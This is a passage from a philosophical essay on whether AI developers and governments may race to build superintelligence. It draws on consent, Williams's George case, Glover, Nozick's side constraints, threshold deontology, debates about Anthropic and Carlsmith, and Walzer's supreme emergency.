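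Hansson seems right that people who lose a vote have not consented. But a vote may still affect what it is permissible to do to them. Suppose a ward has 100 patients with the illness and, for simplicity, that there is a 30% chance it will kill them all and a 70% chance it will kill none of them. The only treatment is a gas that spreads through the ventilation. It has an 85% chance of curing the whole ward and a 15% chance of killing everyone in it.

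If all 100 patients refuse, the doctors may not release the gas. If 99 want it and one refuses, it is hard to believe that her refusal should keep the others at twice the risk. The doctors would infringe her right, but they could tell her that they were protecting the other 99, which a surgeon could not say to a patient who refused an ordinary operation. If 60 want the gas and 40 do not, much depends on whether the doctors held a vote or assumed the result.

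The same reasoning applies to racing. A developer doesn't infringe the rights of people who have freely agreed to the risk. It needs a lesser-evil justification for imposing the risk on those who refuse, and that justification can't rely only on the benefit to them, because they turned that benefit down. It has to include the benefit to people who want the developer's protection, and there are not many of them if most people refuse.

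### What the public has said

Surveys give some idea of how a vote might go, at least in the United States. In late September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered US voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including science, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it. In the same survey, 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it.

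Other polls asked about the pace of development. In a national poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace "about right" and 8% thought it "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what US companies should do. Of those polled, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing it down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

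These results fit an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. People are less hostile to AI as a whole. When researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, 49.5% disagreed.

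None of these questions covered the racing argument. Somebody who opposes companies building superintelligence might still prefer a 15% risk to a 30% one if those were the only options. So the 58% have not exactly refused the risk, but they have not agreed to it either, and other answers suggest that the argument would be unpopular. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, the rival that American defenders of racing mention most.

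People would also have to trust whoever supplies the risk figures. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People who want those standards met first have not agreed to the risk now, just as a patient who wants another doctor to check first has not agreed to an operation today. The polls also covered only Americans, who are about one in 25 of the people at risk.

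### Does everyone gain?

The same-people argument would have some force even without consent if everyone's prospects improved. When the danger is extinction and the developer's estimates are right, everyone's chance of being killed falls by the same amount. Once other benefits also count, people's interests diverge.

Whether a person benefits from the risk depends partly on their age. Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add 20 years to each person's life. A woman with ten years left could expect 0.7 × 30 = 21 years if it were launched, a gain of 11. A boy with 70 years left could expect 0.7 × 90 = 63, a loss of seven, so launching would benefit her at his expense. If success brought 1,400 years, both would gain enormously. The claim that everyone benefits therefore depends on how much longer people would live.

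Bostrom accepts that there are such conflicts. He thinks that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour launching earlier. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 160 million people would die during a delay of 2.6 years, and an earlier launch might have saved many of them.

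This is the best reason to think that caution also trades some people off against others. But it holds only if the poor would receive the treatment. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that those who launched the system might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he sets these matters aside. A family that can't get to a clinic would run the same risk of extinction as the developer's shareholders but be much less likely to benefit.

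Nationality matters to the racing argument for another reason. If the developer averts extinction, it protects people in Shanghai as much as people in San Francisco. But if it averts domination by a hostile state, some citizens of that state may not think they were in danger. They would still bear the risk from the developer's own system, so in their view the developer has endangered them to save somebody else, as if it had turned a trolley towards them.

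The fact that developers would die along with everybody else may not be reassuring. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks. Developers' willingness to take a risk themselves therefore doesn't show that everyone else should take it.

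Life expectancy also doesn't show how deaths are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom allows that one could treat the risk as the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. His simple model therefore can't distinguish a 15% chance that everyone dies from the certainty that 15% of people, picked at random, will die. Each person faces the same risk of death beforehand in both cases. But the second launch would certainly kill 1.2 billion people for the benefit of the rest, and it would be hard to deny that they had been traded off for the survivors.

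Racing also helps future generations if it lowers the total risk of extinction, but gambling on a cure for ageing could prevent them from ever existing in order to lengthen the lives of people already alive. Bostrom considers only existing people in these models, although his earlier work emphasised future people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to stake everything on tiny chances of immortality, and would probably have led to extinction long ago. Bostrom replied that voters and governments in practice give little weight to people who might live in the distant future, and that it can be useful to work out what a theoretical position implies. He had already told Kulveit that he would not defend concern for existing people alone as the correct view.

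Habryka also pointed out that people alive today care about what happens to humanity after them. Bostrom allows for some concern for others in his models. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. But unborn people cannot return the concern that living people feel for them, so that concern isn't cancelled out. Someone might refuse a gamble that would raise her life expectancy because it might leave no one to come after her, but a calculation based on her life expectancy would still count her as benefiting.

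## "Someone else will build it": other people's wrongdoing as a reason

Comparing racing to surgery overlooks that a rival consists of people who could stop, whereas an illness runs its course unless somebody operates. If those people build something that endangers everyone, they do wrong, and the careful developer is giving their wrongdoing as its reason for doing something similar. Philosophers debated reasons of this kind long before frontier AI existed, often using the example of a fictional chemist called George.

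### George the chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the case of George in *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, the 1973 book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist says that if George refuses, the laboratory will still exist, and the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research with greater zeal.

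A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's well-being, would say that George obviously should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubts that this is right. In a second case, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain says that if Jim shoots one of them, he will let the others go. Williams allows that Jim perhaps should shoot, but denies that this is obvious.

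Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams calls this negative responsibility, and thinks it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own acts, which he connects with integrity. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is, yet on the utilitarian view he must take the weapons job if the other candidate is a zealot and refuse it if the other candidate is lazy. According to the lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Williams thinks it absurd to expect George to give up his commitments whenever a calculation that partly reflects other people's projects goes against them.

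Another good objection in the notes is that whether corrupt officials or a drought caused a famine surely makes no difference to whether one should send money for relief. Likewise, a developer has no less reason to prevent a catastrophe because a rival would be to blame for it. But sending money wrongs nobody, and Williams's special responsibility matters when the only way to prevent other people's wrongdoing is to do something one would otherwise have no right to do.

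Integrity is still a weak basis for criticising a developer that races. It explains why morality might not *require* George to take the job, but not why taking it would be wrong. A man whose deepest commitment was to chemical weapons would also have integrity. Williams's argument is therefore useful to a developer that wants to stay out of the race and has to answer Frowe, who thinks that anyone permitted to avert a much greater harm is usually required to do so. It does not support the farmer in Bolivia, whose complaint is about the danger to him rather than the developer's commitments.

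George also has a better excuse than most AI companies would. There is one vacancy, so by filling it he keeps the zealot out, and he does good by working slowly. A new AI company doesn't take its rival's place, and it can't get ahead by being slow. George is more like an engineer deciding whether to accept a job at an existing company.

### The consequentialist answer

Consequentialists call George's reluctance squeamishness. They argue that if taking the job would lead to fewer deaths, one man's bad feelings about it can't count for much. Williams replies that this begs the question. George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and one can dismiss it as mere discomfort only after deciding that the belief is false.

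A gentler answer is that utilitarianism may itself support refusing, once we count the effects on George's character and the example he sets. Williams thinks people often invent such effects to reach a respectable conclusion. George's decision is too private to set much of a precedent, and hardly anybody will ever be in Jim's position. Williams seems right about those two cases, but an AI company makes its decision in public, in front of other companies that face the same choice, and some of them will cite it.

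*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) gives the fullest consequentialist treatment of the excuse. It begins with a scientist who admits it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but correctly says that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. If that is a good excuse, it covers nearly everything, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or an overseer of gas chambers. Yet anyone who thinks only consequences matter will find it hard to say what is wrong with the excuse.

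Glover separates the argument that someone else will do it anyway from the claim that one person's part is too small to matter, which he refutes with a story about bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's dinner, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later they feel guilty, so on their next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl, a loss too small for any villager to notice. The bandits eat as much as before and the villagers again go hungry, but now each bandit can say that he did no perceptible harm to anyone. Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person has done his fraction of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

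On that principle, an engineer can't excuse himself by pointing out that a thousand other people work on the same system. The 10% project has 800 million expected deaths, so an equal share among a thousand staff is 800,000 each. But the principle doesn't rule out the excuse that someone else would have taken his place. If another engineer would have done exactly the same work, his refusal would not have reduced the expected deaths.

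Glover thinks the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", fails because, as the philosopher David Lyons had argued, the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if all biologists worked on chemical weapons. But if biologists worked on them only where someone equally able would otherwise have taken the job, then, side effects apart, there would be no more weapons than if they had all refused. One can rule out such descriptions by refusing to consider what others will do, but the results may be much worse. A state that disarmed because it would be good if every state disarmed might be the only one to do so, and be destroyed.

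Glover gives side effects more weight. If the scientist refuses, he can do something more useful, which the other candidates might not have done. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he has to keep up a deception for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. There may also be what Glover calls a spiral, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others do it, as when people sell a currency because they see others selling. A developer that withdrew might start such a spiral, though whether it would is an empirical question.

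The work can also outlast the reason for doing it. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* considers a scientist who does weapons research because of some pressing circumstance and loses control of the results when circumstances change. The Manhattan Project's implosion design is still part of thermonuclear arsenals, although its inventors' original concerns faded long ago. Similarly, a developer might build an AI system only because it feared one particular company, and its methods would remain in use after that company went bankrupt.

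Glover admits that side effects can't settle every case. His scientist might have no influence on his colleagues, a large family to support and little prospect of other work, which is more or less George's situation. In that case, Glover accepts that there is nothing wrong with taking the job.

Some people would still refuse. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires such people but thinks they may be making the wrong choice, often at somebody else's expense. He compares them to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a burning lake with an onion, the one thing she ever gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

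### Infringing a right to protect more rights

The onion story is a fair criticism of anyone who refuses in order to stay pure, but one can also refuse for the sake of the person one would otherwise harm. In Thomson's example, a doctor has caused the organ failure of five patients and could save them by killing a healthy man for his organs. If the doctor cared only about keeping his own record clean, he would kill the man, because then he would have killed one person instead of five. Most people think he must not. The prohibition seems to be there mainly to protect the healthy man, not the doctor's record.

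This leads to a problem that Nozick raised in *Moral Constraints and the State*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Suppose that people's rights matter so much that we should aim to minimize violations of them. Under this view, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights", an official should punish a man he knows to be innocent if that would pacify a mob that is killing and burning its way through a town, since the mob would violate many more rights than the official would. Nozick himself holds that rights are side constraints, which limit what each person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of minimizing rights violations.

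He then asks whether that is irrational. If it is so important for a right not to be violated, why refuse to violate it once when this would prevent more violations of it? Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, gives a minimal version of the problem. One person can wrong somebody and thereby stop two others from each wrongfully doing the same thing to somebody else. Most people think she must not, even though her refusal leads to two wrongs instead of one.

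Nozick answers that people are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist suffers a little now to spare himself more suffering later. But when the official punishes the innocent man so that the mob will go home, one man suffers and other people benefit, and there is no larger being called society that does both.

This is true, but the people in the mob's path are also separate, each with only one life. Their separateness doesn't explain why the official should refrain from punishing the one man rather than protect the fifty from the mob. A different answer appeals to people's moral standing. Bruns (2021) argues in a doctoral thesis that constraints stop looking paradoxical if morality gives this standing priority over what might happen to people. If the official may punish an innocent man whenever that prevents enough other injustices, then everyone in the town has the standing of someone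 whom officials may punish for the crimes of others. If he may not, everyone has a higher standing, including the people the mob kills, because the mob wrongs them without changing what anyone is permitted to do to them. But someone whom a mob is about to kill might gladly give up a little standing to be rescued.

The argument from separateness is weaker still against racing, because when both racing and not racing risk extinction, everyone at risk is more like the dental patient than the innocent man. Nozick saw that his argument did not cover such cases. He says that ruling out the use of force on someone for that person's own benefit takes further steps, which must start from the fact that each person has his own life to lead. The objection to racing then becomes the one about consent, that a dentist may not drill without the patient's permission.

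### Should one prefer five killings to one?

Chappell sharpens the paradox by asking what an onlooker should hope for. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) describes five people who are each about to murder a different victim. A sixth person could stop them all by killing someone else. If he ought to refuse, it seems we should want him to refuse, and therefore prefer five killings to one. Chappell's earlier *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020) calls this preference odd, since nobody would ordinarily prefer five killings to one.

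It gets odder if the protagonist's plan might fail. If each of the five murders counts as 1, together they are as bad as 5. Anyone who prefers the five murders must think that killing one person to prevent them is worse than 5. If he kills his victim but the five murders happen anyway, the total is worse than 10. The failed attempt is then more than twice as bad as the five murders alone, although it involves only one more death, so that victim would have to matter more than the other five together.

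A deontologist can avoid this result by denying that onlookers should always hope that people do what they ought to do. Suppose an official framed an innocent man and so prevented a riot that would have killed fifty people. Someone who reads about it years later may be relieved that the fifty lived and still think the official belonged in prison. The constraint's extra weight applies to the person who would break it, while everyone else may count the six victims equally. On this view, an onlooker sometimes hopes that somebody will do wrong, which is uncomfortable but seems true to life.

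Likewise, a citizen may prefer a total risk of 17% to one of 20%, and so hope that the careful AI developer joins the race, without granting that it has any right to endanger her. Even if a poll found that most people preferred the lower risk, it would not follow that they had waived their objection to being endangered.

### What a threshold adds

Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may show that there are limits on sacrificing one person for others, but not that such sacrifice is never permissible, whatever the numbers. A threshold deontologist can agree with Nozick that an official must not frame a man to prevent five murders, but say that he may do so to prevent a thousand.

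This removes part of the paradox, because a threshold deontologist does care how many rights other people violate, but she will violate one right only if doing so prevents enough other violations. If *k* is 10, she will refuse to kill one person to prevent nine murders, and Chappell's question about what to hope for still arises. But she doesn't have to defend refusing to kill one person to prevent a million murders.

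Nozick would still object. He imagines borrowing a tool on the condition that one does not use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a stated amount, and he says it is still a tool, even with respect to that condition. By the same reasoning, a person whom others may use once enough is at stake is still partly a resource for them. The comparison overlooks that people, unlike tools, can be owed an apology or compensation even after their rights have been overridden. But it does suggest that a developer that thinks it has crossed the threshold and owes the public nothing for the danger is treating people much as Nozick describes.

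A threshold deontologist also has to decide whether harm that wrongdoers would cause counts for more than harm from nature. Suppose that a developer could avert a 20% risk of extinction by imposing one of 4%. It is hard to see why the case for doing so should be stronger if the 20% came from a reckless company than from an asteroid, since the victims would lose just as much. If anything, the case is stronger with the asteroid, because endangering people may be the only way to stop it. People can be persuaded, sued or bound by treaty, so when the danger comes from their choices, the developer has to show that it could not have changed their minds or got someone with more power to restrain them.

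### May one murder Bob because others plan to?

In the LessWrong argument about Anthropic, Ben Pace and Neel Nanda disagreed about whether the ordinary rules still apply in a race. Pace argued that rules have exceptions, but that other people breaking a rule isn't one of them. If several people are planning to murder a man called Bob, that doesn't permit anyone else to try to murder him in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. Pace said that people also may not build a "doomsday machine" because others are building them. He considers that a far greater sin than murder, and thinks the rule against it is just as simple.

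Nanda thought the comparison with murder left out the main point. If you don't kill Bob, he normally lives, whereas if a company stays out of the race, another may build the machine and everyone may die anyway. Nanda agreed that it would be highly reckless to push for frontier AI if one company alone could cause extinction, because that company could remove the danger by stopping. But no company is in that position, so Nanda proposed an exception to the rule. Someone may act in a way that creates some new danger if catastrophe is already a realistic prospect and they believe, even after allowing for their own biases and overconfidence, that acting will make it less likely. Nanda defended this as a principle and did not claim that Anthropic's conduct met it.

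The case of Bob is less clear than Pace suggests. Suppose a gang will hire an assassin who has a 30% chance of killing him, but an undercover police officer takes the contract instead. To keep the gang from hiring someone else, she has to shoot at Bob's car, and although she aims to miss, there is a 15% chance she will kill him. If there is no way to warn Bob or arrest the gang, many people would think it permissible for her to shoot. Few would think so if she could have phoned him, or if she took the contract because it paid well. So Pace seems right that other people's plans don't justify anything by themselves, and Nanda that they can be part of a justification. The officer's justification depends on her purpose and on having no better option, as well as on halving the risk.

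Pace also argued that people should follow rules such as "don't lie" partly because they are bad at predicting what will happen if they break them. Pace mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried might regret particular deals, but Pace would say that he should have stopped before taking customers' deposits. This argument is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls indirect consequentialism, which judges rules by their results and actions by the rules. Because the argument justifies a rule by its results, Nanda could ask whether the rule has good results in a situation as unusual as this one.

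The answer depends on how often developers misjudge the exception. Suppose that ten developers each sincerely conclude that joining the race would lower the total risk by 3 percentage points. If four are right and the other six would each raise it by 3 points, letting all ten join adds 6 points overall. A flat ban would be better, even though it would stop four developers from lowering the risk. If eight were right, the ban would leave the total risk 18 points higher than letting all ten join. Nobody knows the real proportion, but people who stand to make billions of dollars from one answer are poorly placed to correct for their own bias, as Nanda's proviso requires them to do.

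The two also argued about whether building a third such project could ever be respectable. Pace compared AI companies to two political factions whose supporters want to commit genocide, and said that this doesn't make it right to found a third faction that also wants genocide but has wiser leaders. Nanda was comfortable with founding one if it made genocide less likely. As with the police officer, much depends on what the third faction would do. It might win power and restrain its supporters, or it might just become another genocidal faction.

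Pace allowed one "morally murky" exception, for a company that openly asked to be shut down, lobbied hard for governments to close the whole industry, and carried on only if they didn't. Nanda at first took this to mean that they agreed in principle and differed only on how strong the reason had to be, since Pace evidently thought that there could be a good enough one. Other participants objected that publicly asking to be stopped matters because it bears on consent, and because it means the company is acting in a way that would leave everyone much better off if all its rivals did the same. They did not see it as just another benefit to weigh against the harms. Nanda found that reasonable, and was happy to hold Anthropic to the standard of acting as one would want others to act.

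That standard is demanding. A company that joins the race to make it safer fails the standard if it lobbies against a law that would bind all its competitors equally, because such a law would remove the reason the company gave for joining.

### Carlsmith joins Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where much of his work was on the danger from advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts most of what critics of racing say. He puts the chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thinks no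 private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person.

He also denies that benefits such as better medicine and faster economic growth justify the present risk of building superintelligence. He thinks that even selfish people who cared only about the near future would probably do better to wait a few years for safer methods. (Bostrom's models can produce a similar result when the initial risk is high and research reduces it quickly.) He says the only viable kind of justification left for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He adds that people often use this justification badly, as when they say that others will build it regardless and they want to be part of the action.

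Carlsmith rests the whole case on premises 3 to 5 of the racing argument. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. It can share safety research, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour in its models and support regulation, and he expects this to outweigh its part in speeding up the race. He also feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he does not claim that the benefits are several times greater than the harms. Someone who believes the rest of humanity has a right against the risk could therefore accept everything he says and still think Anthropic falls short of the threshold.

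Carlsmith treats his own decision as a separate matter. He thinks it can be right to work at a company that does more harm than good, if one's own work there does good. Someone who joins an organisation should expect by default to strengthen whatever it is already doing, but a person working on safety may push in another direction. He does not try to settle in detail whether such work is permissible as well as beneficial. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are acting rightly. The intuition is easy to share in some cases. A woman who fits brakes at a factory that makes dangerous cars does not seem to wrong the pedestrians. But if better brakes persuade the public to buy the cars, she also has to consider the harm from having more of them on the road.

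Carlsmith also replies to an argument that each developer should follow the policy it wants all developers to follow. The argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody raced. On some theories of rational choice, a developer should stay out, because others who reason the same way will make the same choice. Carlsmith answers that some participants have said things that suggest they would race whatever anyone else did. Their choices don't depend on the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't expect them to stop if it stops. Anthropic could instead follow the policy that these participants would adopt if they had better values, but Carlsmith finds this less natural. Following that policy would put Anthropic in much the same position as Glover's state that disarms alone.

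The reply is good, but it applies only to participants who would race regardless. Suppose there is one such company and three careful ones that all reason alike. The three can still ask what policy would be best for all of them to follow, and it may well not be for all three to race. It might be better for one to compete with the reckless company while the other two stay out, or for the three to combine. If each joins the race separately because the reckless company can't be reasoned with, two of them may add danger without any benefit.

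One reader thought Carlsmith had written a full justification for *not* joining Anthropic and then drawn the opposite conclusion, and complained that he had overlooked the option of working as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Carlsmith supports coordinated, enforceable limits on AI development and calls them a clear solution in principle to the problem that someone else will build it. But he doubts that everyone worried about AI should work on such limits, since even a pause would be useful mainly for the safety research done during it. He also thinks AI companies can help bring limits about. The reader's point is a version of the necessity condition, and it has more force against someone with Carlsmith's options than against George, who had no other offers.

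Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Another reader asked what conditions would make that the right decision, and whether investors would replace the chief executive who made it. Some rival will probably always be willing to build the next system, so a company can give that reason for every system it builds unless it decides beforehand what would make it stop.

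## Conflicting rights, rival states and supreme emergency

Governments can give a reason for racing that companies can't. A government has a duty to protect its citizens, and they have a right to its protection. If a hostile state were about to gain overwhelming power through AI, a government that did nothing would fail its citizens. But racing also endangers those citizens and everyone abroad without their consent. The government seems to face a conflict between its citizens' right to protection and everyone's right not to have such a risk imposed on them.

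In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct and reject the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches the most capable people at every kind of mental work. Advocates assume that AGI will soon be feasible, and that whoever alone controls it will have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world. They also assume that their own country's safety depends on who gets this advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will.

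This is an argument from national self-interest, which can't by itself justify endangering foreigners. A government must also argue either that its victory would be much better for the whole world, or that its citizens' right to protection outweighs other people's right not to be put at risk.

### When two rights seem to collide

Suppose a river is about to flood a town. The mayor can save the town by opening a sluice, but the water may drown a farmer downstream. The townspeople have a right to the mayor's protection, and the farmer has a right not to be put in danger.

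On Thomson's account, both rights are real, and the mayor should infringe the less stringent one. If he opens the sluice, he still owes the farmer something.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner denies that genuine rights can conflict. A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* illustrates the idea with traffic. Drivers would rather settle in advance who has the right of way than stop at every junction and argue about whose journey matters more. If rights exist to settle such questions in advance, a set of rights that allowed two cars to enter the same junction at once would be faulty. Steiner calls rights that people can all respect together "compossible".

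He thinks rights are compossible only if the actions they protect never overlap, as when one choir has a hall on Tuesdays and another has it on Wednesdays. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) objects that this is stricter than necessary, because actions can overlap without interfering with each other. For example, one person might have a right to practise the piano in the hall while another has a right to paint its ceiling.

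On Steiner's view, either the townspeople never had a right to protection that endangers the farmer, or the farmer never had a right against this danger. A Cato Institute review of Steiner's book *An Essay on Rights* attributes the appearance of conflict to people using "right" to mean "interest". Interests do conflict. Citizens have a strong interest in not living under a foreign tyranny, but that doesn't mean they have a right to whatever would prevent it.

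This is a useful warning, and one advantage of a system of rights that works like traffic law is that everyone knows what they are entitled to. But nobody agreed on a right of way before the race to build AI began. A government that now defines the right against risk to exclude risks taken for national security has assumed the answer it wanted. It would also owe nothing to the people it endangered, since they would have had no right against that risk, and a farmer whose fields the mayor had flooded to save the town would find that hard to accept.

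Alec Walen, a philosopher of law, criticises both approaches in *On Permissible Killing*, an interview with Richard Marshall. He thinks that if we first work out what people may do and only then describe their rights to match, rights become a label for conclusions we reached on other grounds. This objection applies less to Steiner, who ties rights to property, than to a government that redraws rights to suit its policy. Against Thomson, Walen objects that the claim that a permissible act wrongs somebody is obscure. He adds that nobody has explained how much more protection an interest gets when a right covers it, which is a fair complaint about *k*.

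Walen starts from claims instead. The townspeople have claims to be saved, the farmer has a claim not to be harmed, and the mayor compares the strength of these claims. If the townspeople's are stronger, the farmer has no *right* to have the sluice kept shut. But by opening it, the mayor shifts the town's burden onto him, so he normally has a claim to compensation, mainly against the townspeople.

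Walen thinks a claim not to be harmed as a side effect is stronger than a claim to be saved, but not much stronger, so *k* would be close to 1 and an AI race would be easier to justify. However, the citizens whom the race protected would owe compensation to the foreigners it endangered. The low *k* is hard to reconcile with Foot's doctor, who seems to act wrongly if he saves five patients with a gas that kills one bystander as a side effect. Walen's point about who should pay is more convincing, and a follower of Thomson could accept it too.

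### Neutral countries and the rival's own people

A special duty to protect someone does not expand what a person may do to others. A father should feed his own child before a stranger's, but he may not take the other child's dinner so that his own can enjoy a second helping. If his child were starving and the other would only miss a meal, he could take it. A passer-by could also take it for the starving child, which suggests that the justification is the child's need rather than the father's special duty.

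A government may likewise spend money on defending its citizens even if that money could save more lives abroad. But when it endangers foreigners, it has to give their lives the same weight as its citizens' lives. Suppose racing would lower the chance of a rival dominating an alliance of one billion people by 20 percentage points, but raise the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by 2 points. On average, racing would spare 200 million people from domination and kill 160 million. Even if domination were as bad as death, the harm averted would be only 1.25 times the harm imposed. If the rival would dominate the whole world, racing would spare 1.6 billion people and the ratio would be 10 to 1. The government's case is therefore much stronger if foreigners also need protection from the rival.

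In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) defends the right of states to stay neutral even when their joining a war would save lives overall. He thinks the lives of a neutral country's citizens are not a resource for other countries to distribute. President Wilson argued in 1917 that neutrality was no longer feasible because the peace and freedom of the world were at stake. Walzer accepts that a danger everybody shares would weaken the right to stay neutral. But he finds it very strange, looking back, that anyone thought the First World War posed such a danger, and he holds that neutral countries may judge the matter for themselves. Brazilians may similarly doubt that an American defeat in AI would bring tyranny to Brazil.

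Neutral countries are worse off in an AI race than in most wars, because a country like Brazil can't protect its people from extinction by staying out. A state that endangers neutral countries needs a real justification, not just an admission of what it is doing. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that the invasion was wrong, pleaded necessity, and promised to repair the wrong once Germany had achieved its military aims. Walzer still regards the invasion as a clear crime. Even if a racing state has a justification, it owes neutral countries something while the danger lasts, such as access to its evidence about the risks and a voice in setting safety standards.

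People in the rival state have the same rights. After the bombing of Hiroshima, President Truman told Americans that the United States had used the bomb against those who attacked Pearl Harbor. Walzer asks how the people of Hiroshima had forfeited their rights. He thinks they weren't liable, even if their taxes had paid for some of the planes or they had celebrated the attack. A nurse in Chengdu has even less to do with Chinese AI policy, and she can't vote her government out.

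The engineers who build a rival's system may have weaker claims not to be harmed. Walen thinks this is true of people who pose a threat they have no right to pose, even if they are not at fault. But if this applies to the rival's engineers, it also applies to the careful developer's, unless that developer has already shown that it is permitted to impose the risk.

### Walzer's exception

Walzer holds that armies must not attack civilians except in what he calls a supreme emergency, a phrase he takes from Churchill. His maxim is to do justice "unless the heavens are (really) about to fall". He thinks the rules of war should hold fully until the last minute, and that only a catastrophe can then override them. He rejects the view that they should loosen gradually as one side's cause becomes more just.

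For Walzer, a supreme emergency requires a danger that is both imminent and of an exceptional and horrifying kind. An army about to lose a border province meets only the first condition, and a country that fears enslavement in thirty years meets only the second. Once both conditions hold and there is no other way to fight and win, the only limits are usefulness and proportionality. This makes Walzer's view close to a fixed threshold, but he adds that the victims' rights still stand when leaders override them, and that the leaders must bear the guilt.

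His main example is the British bombing of German cities, which killed about 300,000 people, most of them civilians. In late 1940 the British began aiming at city centres, partly because their bombers flew at night and could not hit anything smaller. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it.

Walzer thinks the policy was justifiable at first. From the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, a Nazi victory seemed close, its consequences would have been immeasurably awful, and Britain had no other offensive weapon. Leaders had to wager a definite crime against the evil of a Nazi victory. He declines to put numbers on the wager, but holds that the more certain a German victory looked without the bombing, the stronger the justification.

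By July 1942 Churchill was saying that Russian resistance and American help had opened other ways to win the war. The bombing still intensified, and most of its victims died after this point. Its defenders now argued that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer thinks this argument could not justify the bombing, even if it was true, because catastrophe was no longer imminent.

Bellamy criticizes the exception in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*. He argues that Walzer grounds the immunity of civilians in fundamental rights but then lets the survival of a political community outweigh them, which is very hard to distinguish from utilitarianism. He also disputes that Britain stood alone in 1940 and that bombing cities was its only option. He points out that Britain had considerable help from Australia, Canada and India, and he thinks there is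 always a better alternative, usually attacking military targets.

The first objection applies to every form of threshold deontology, and Moore's account of stringency partly answers it. The second is more damaging. Walzer admits that his version of the decision is partly a "fantasy", and if his best example depends on altered facts, real leaders should be slow to conclude that they have run out of options.

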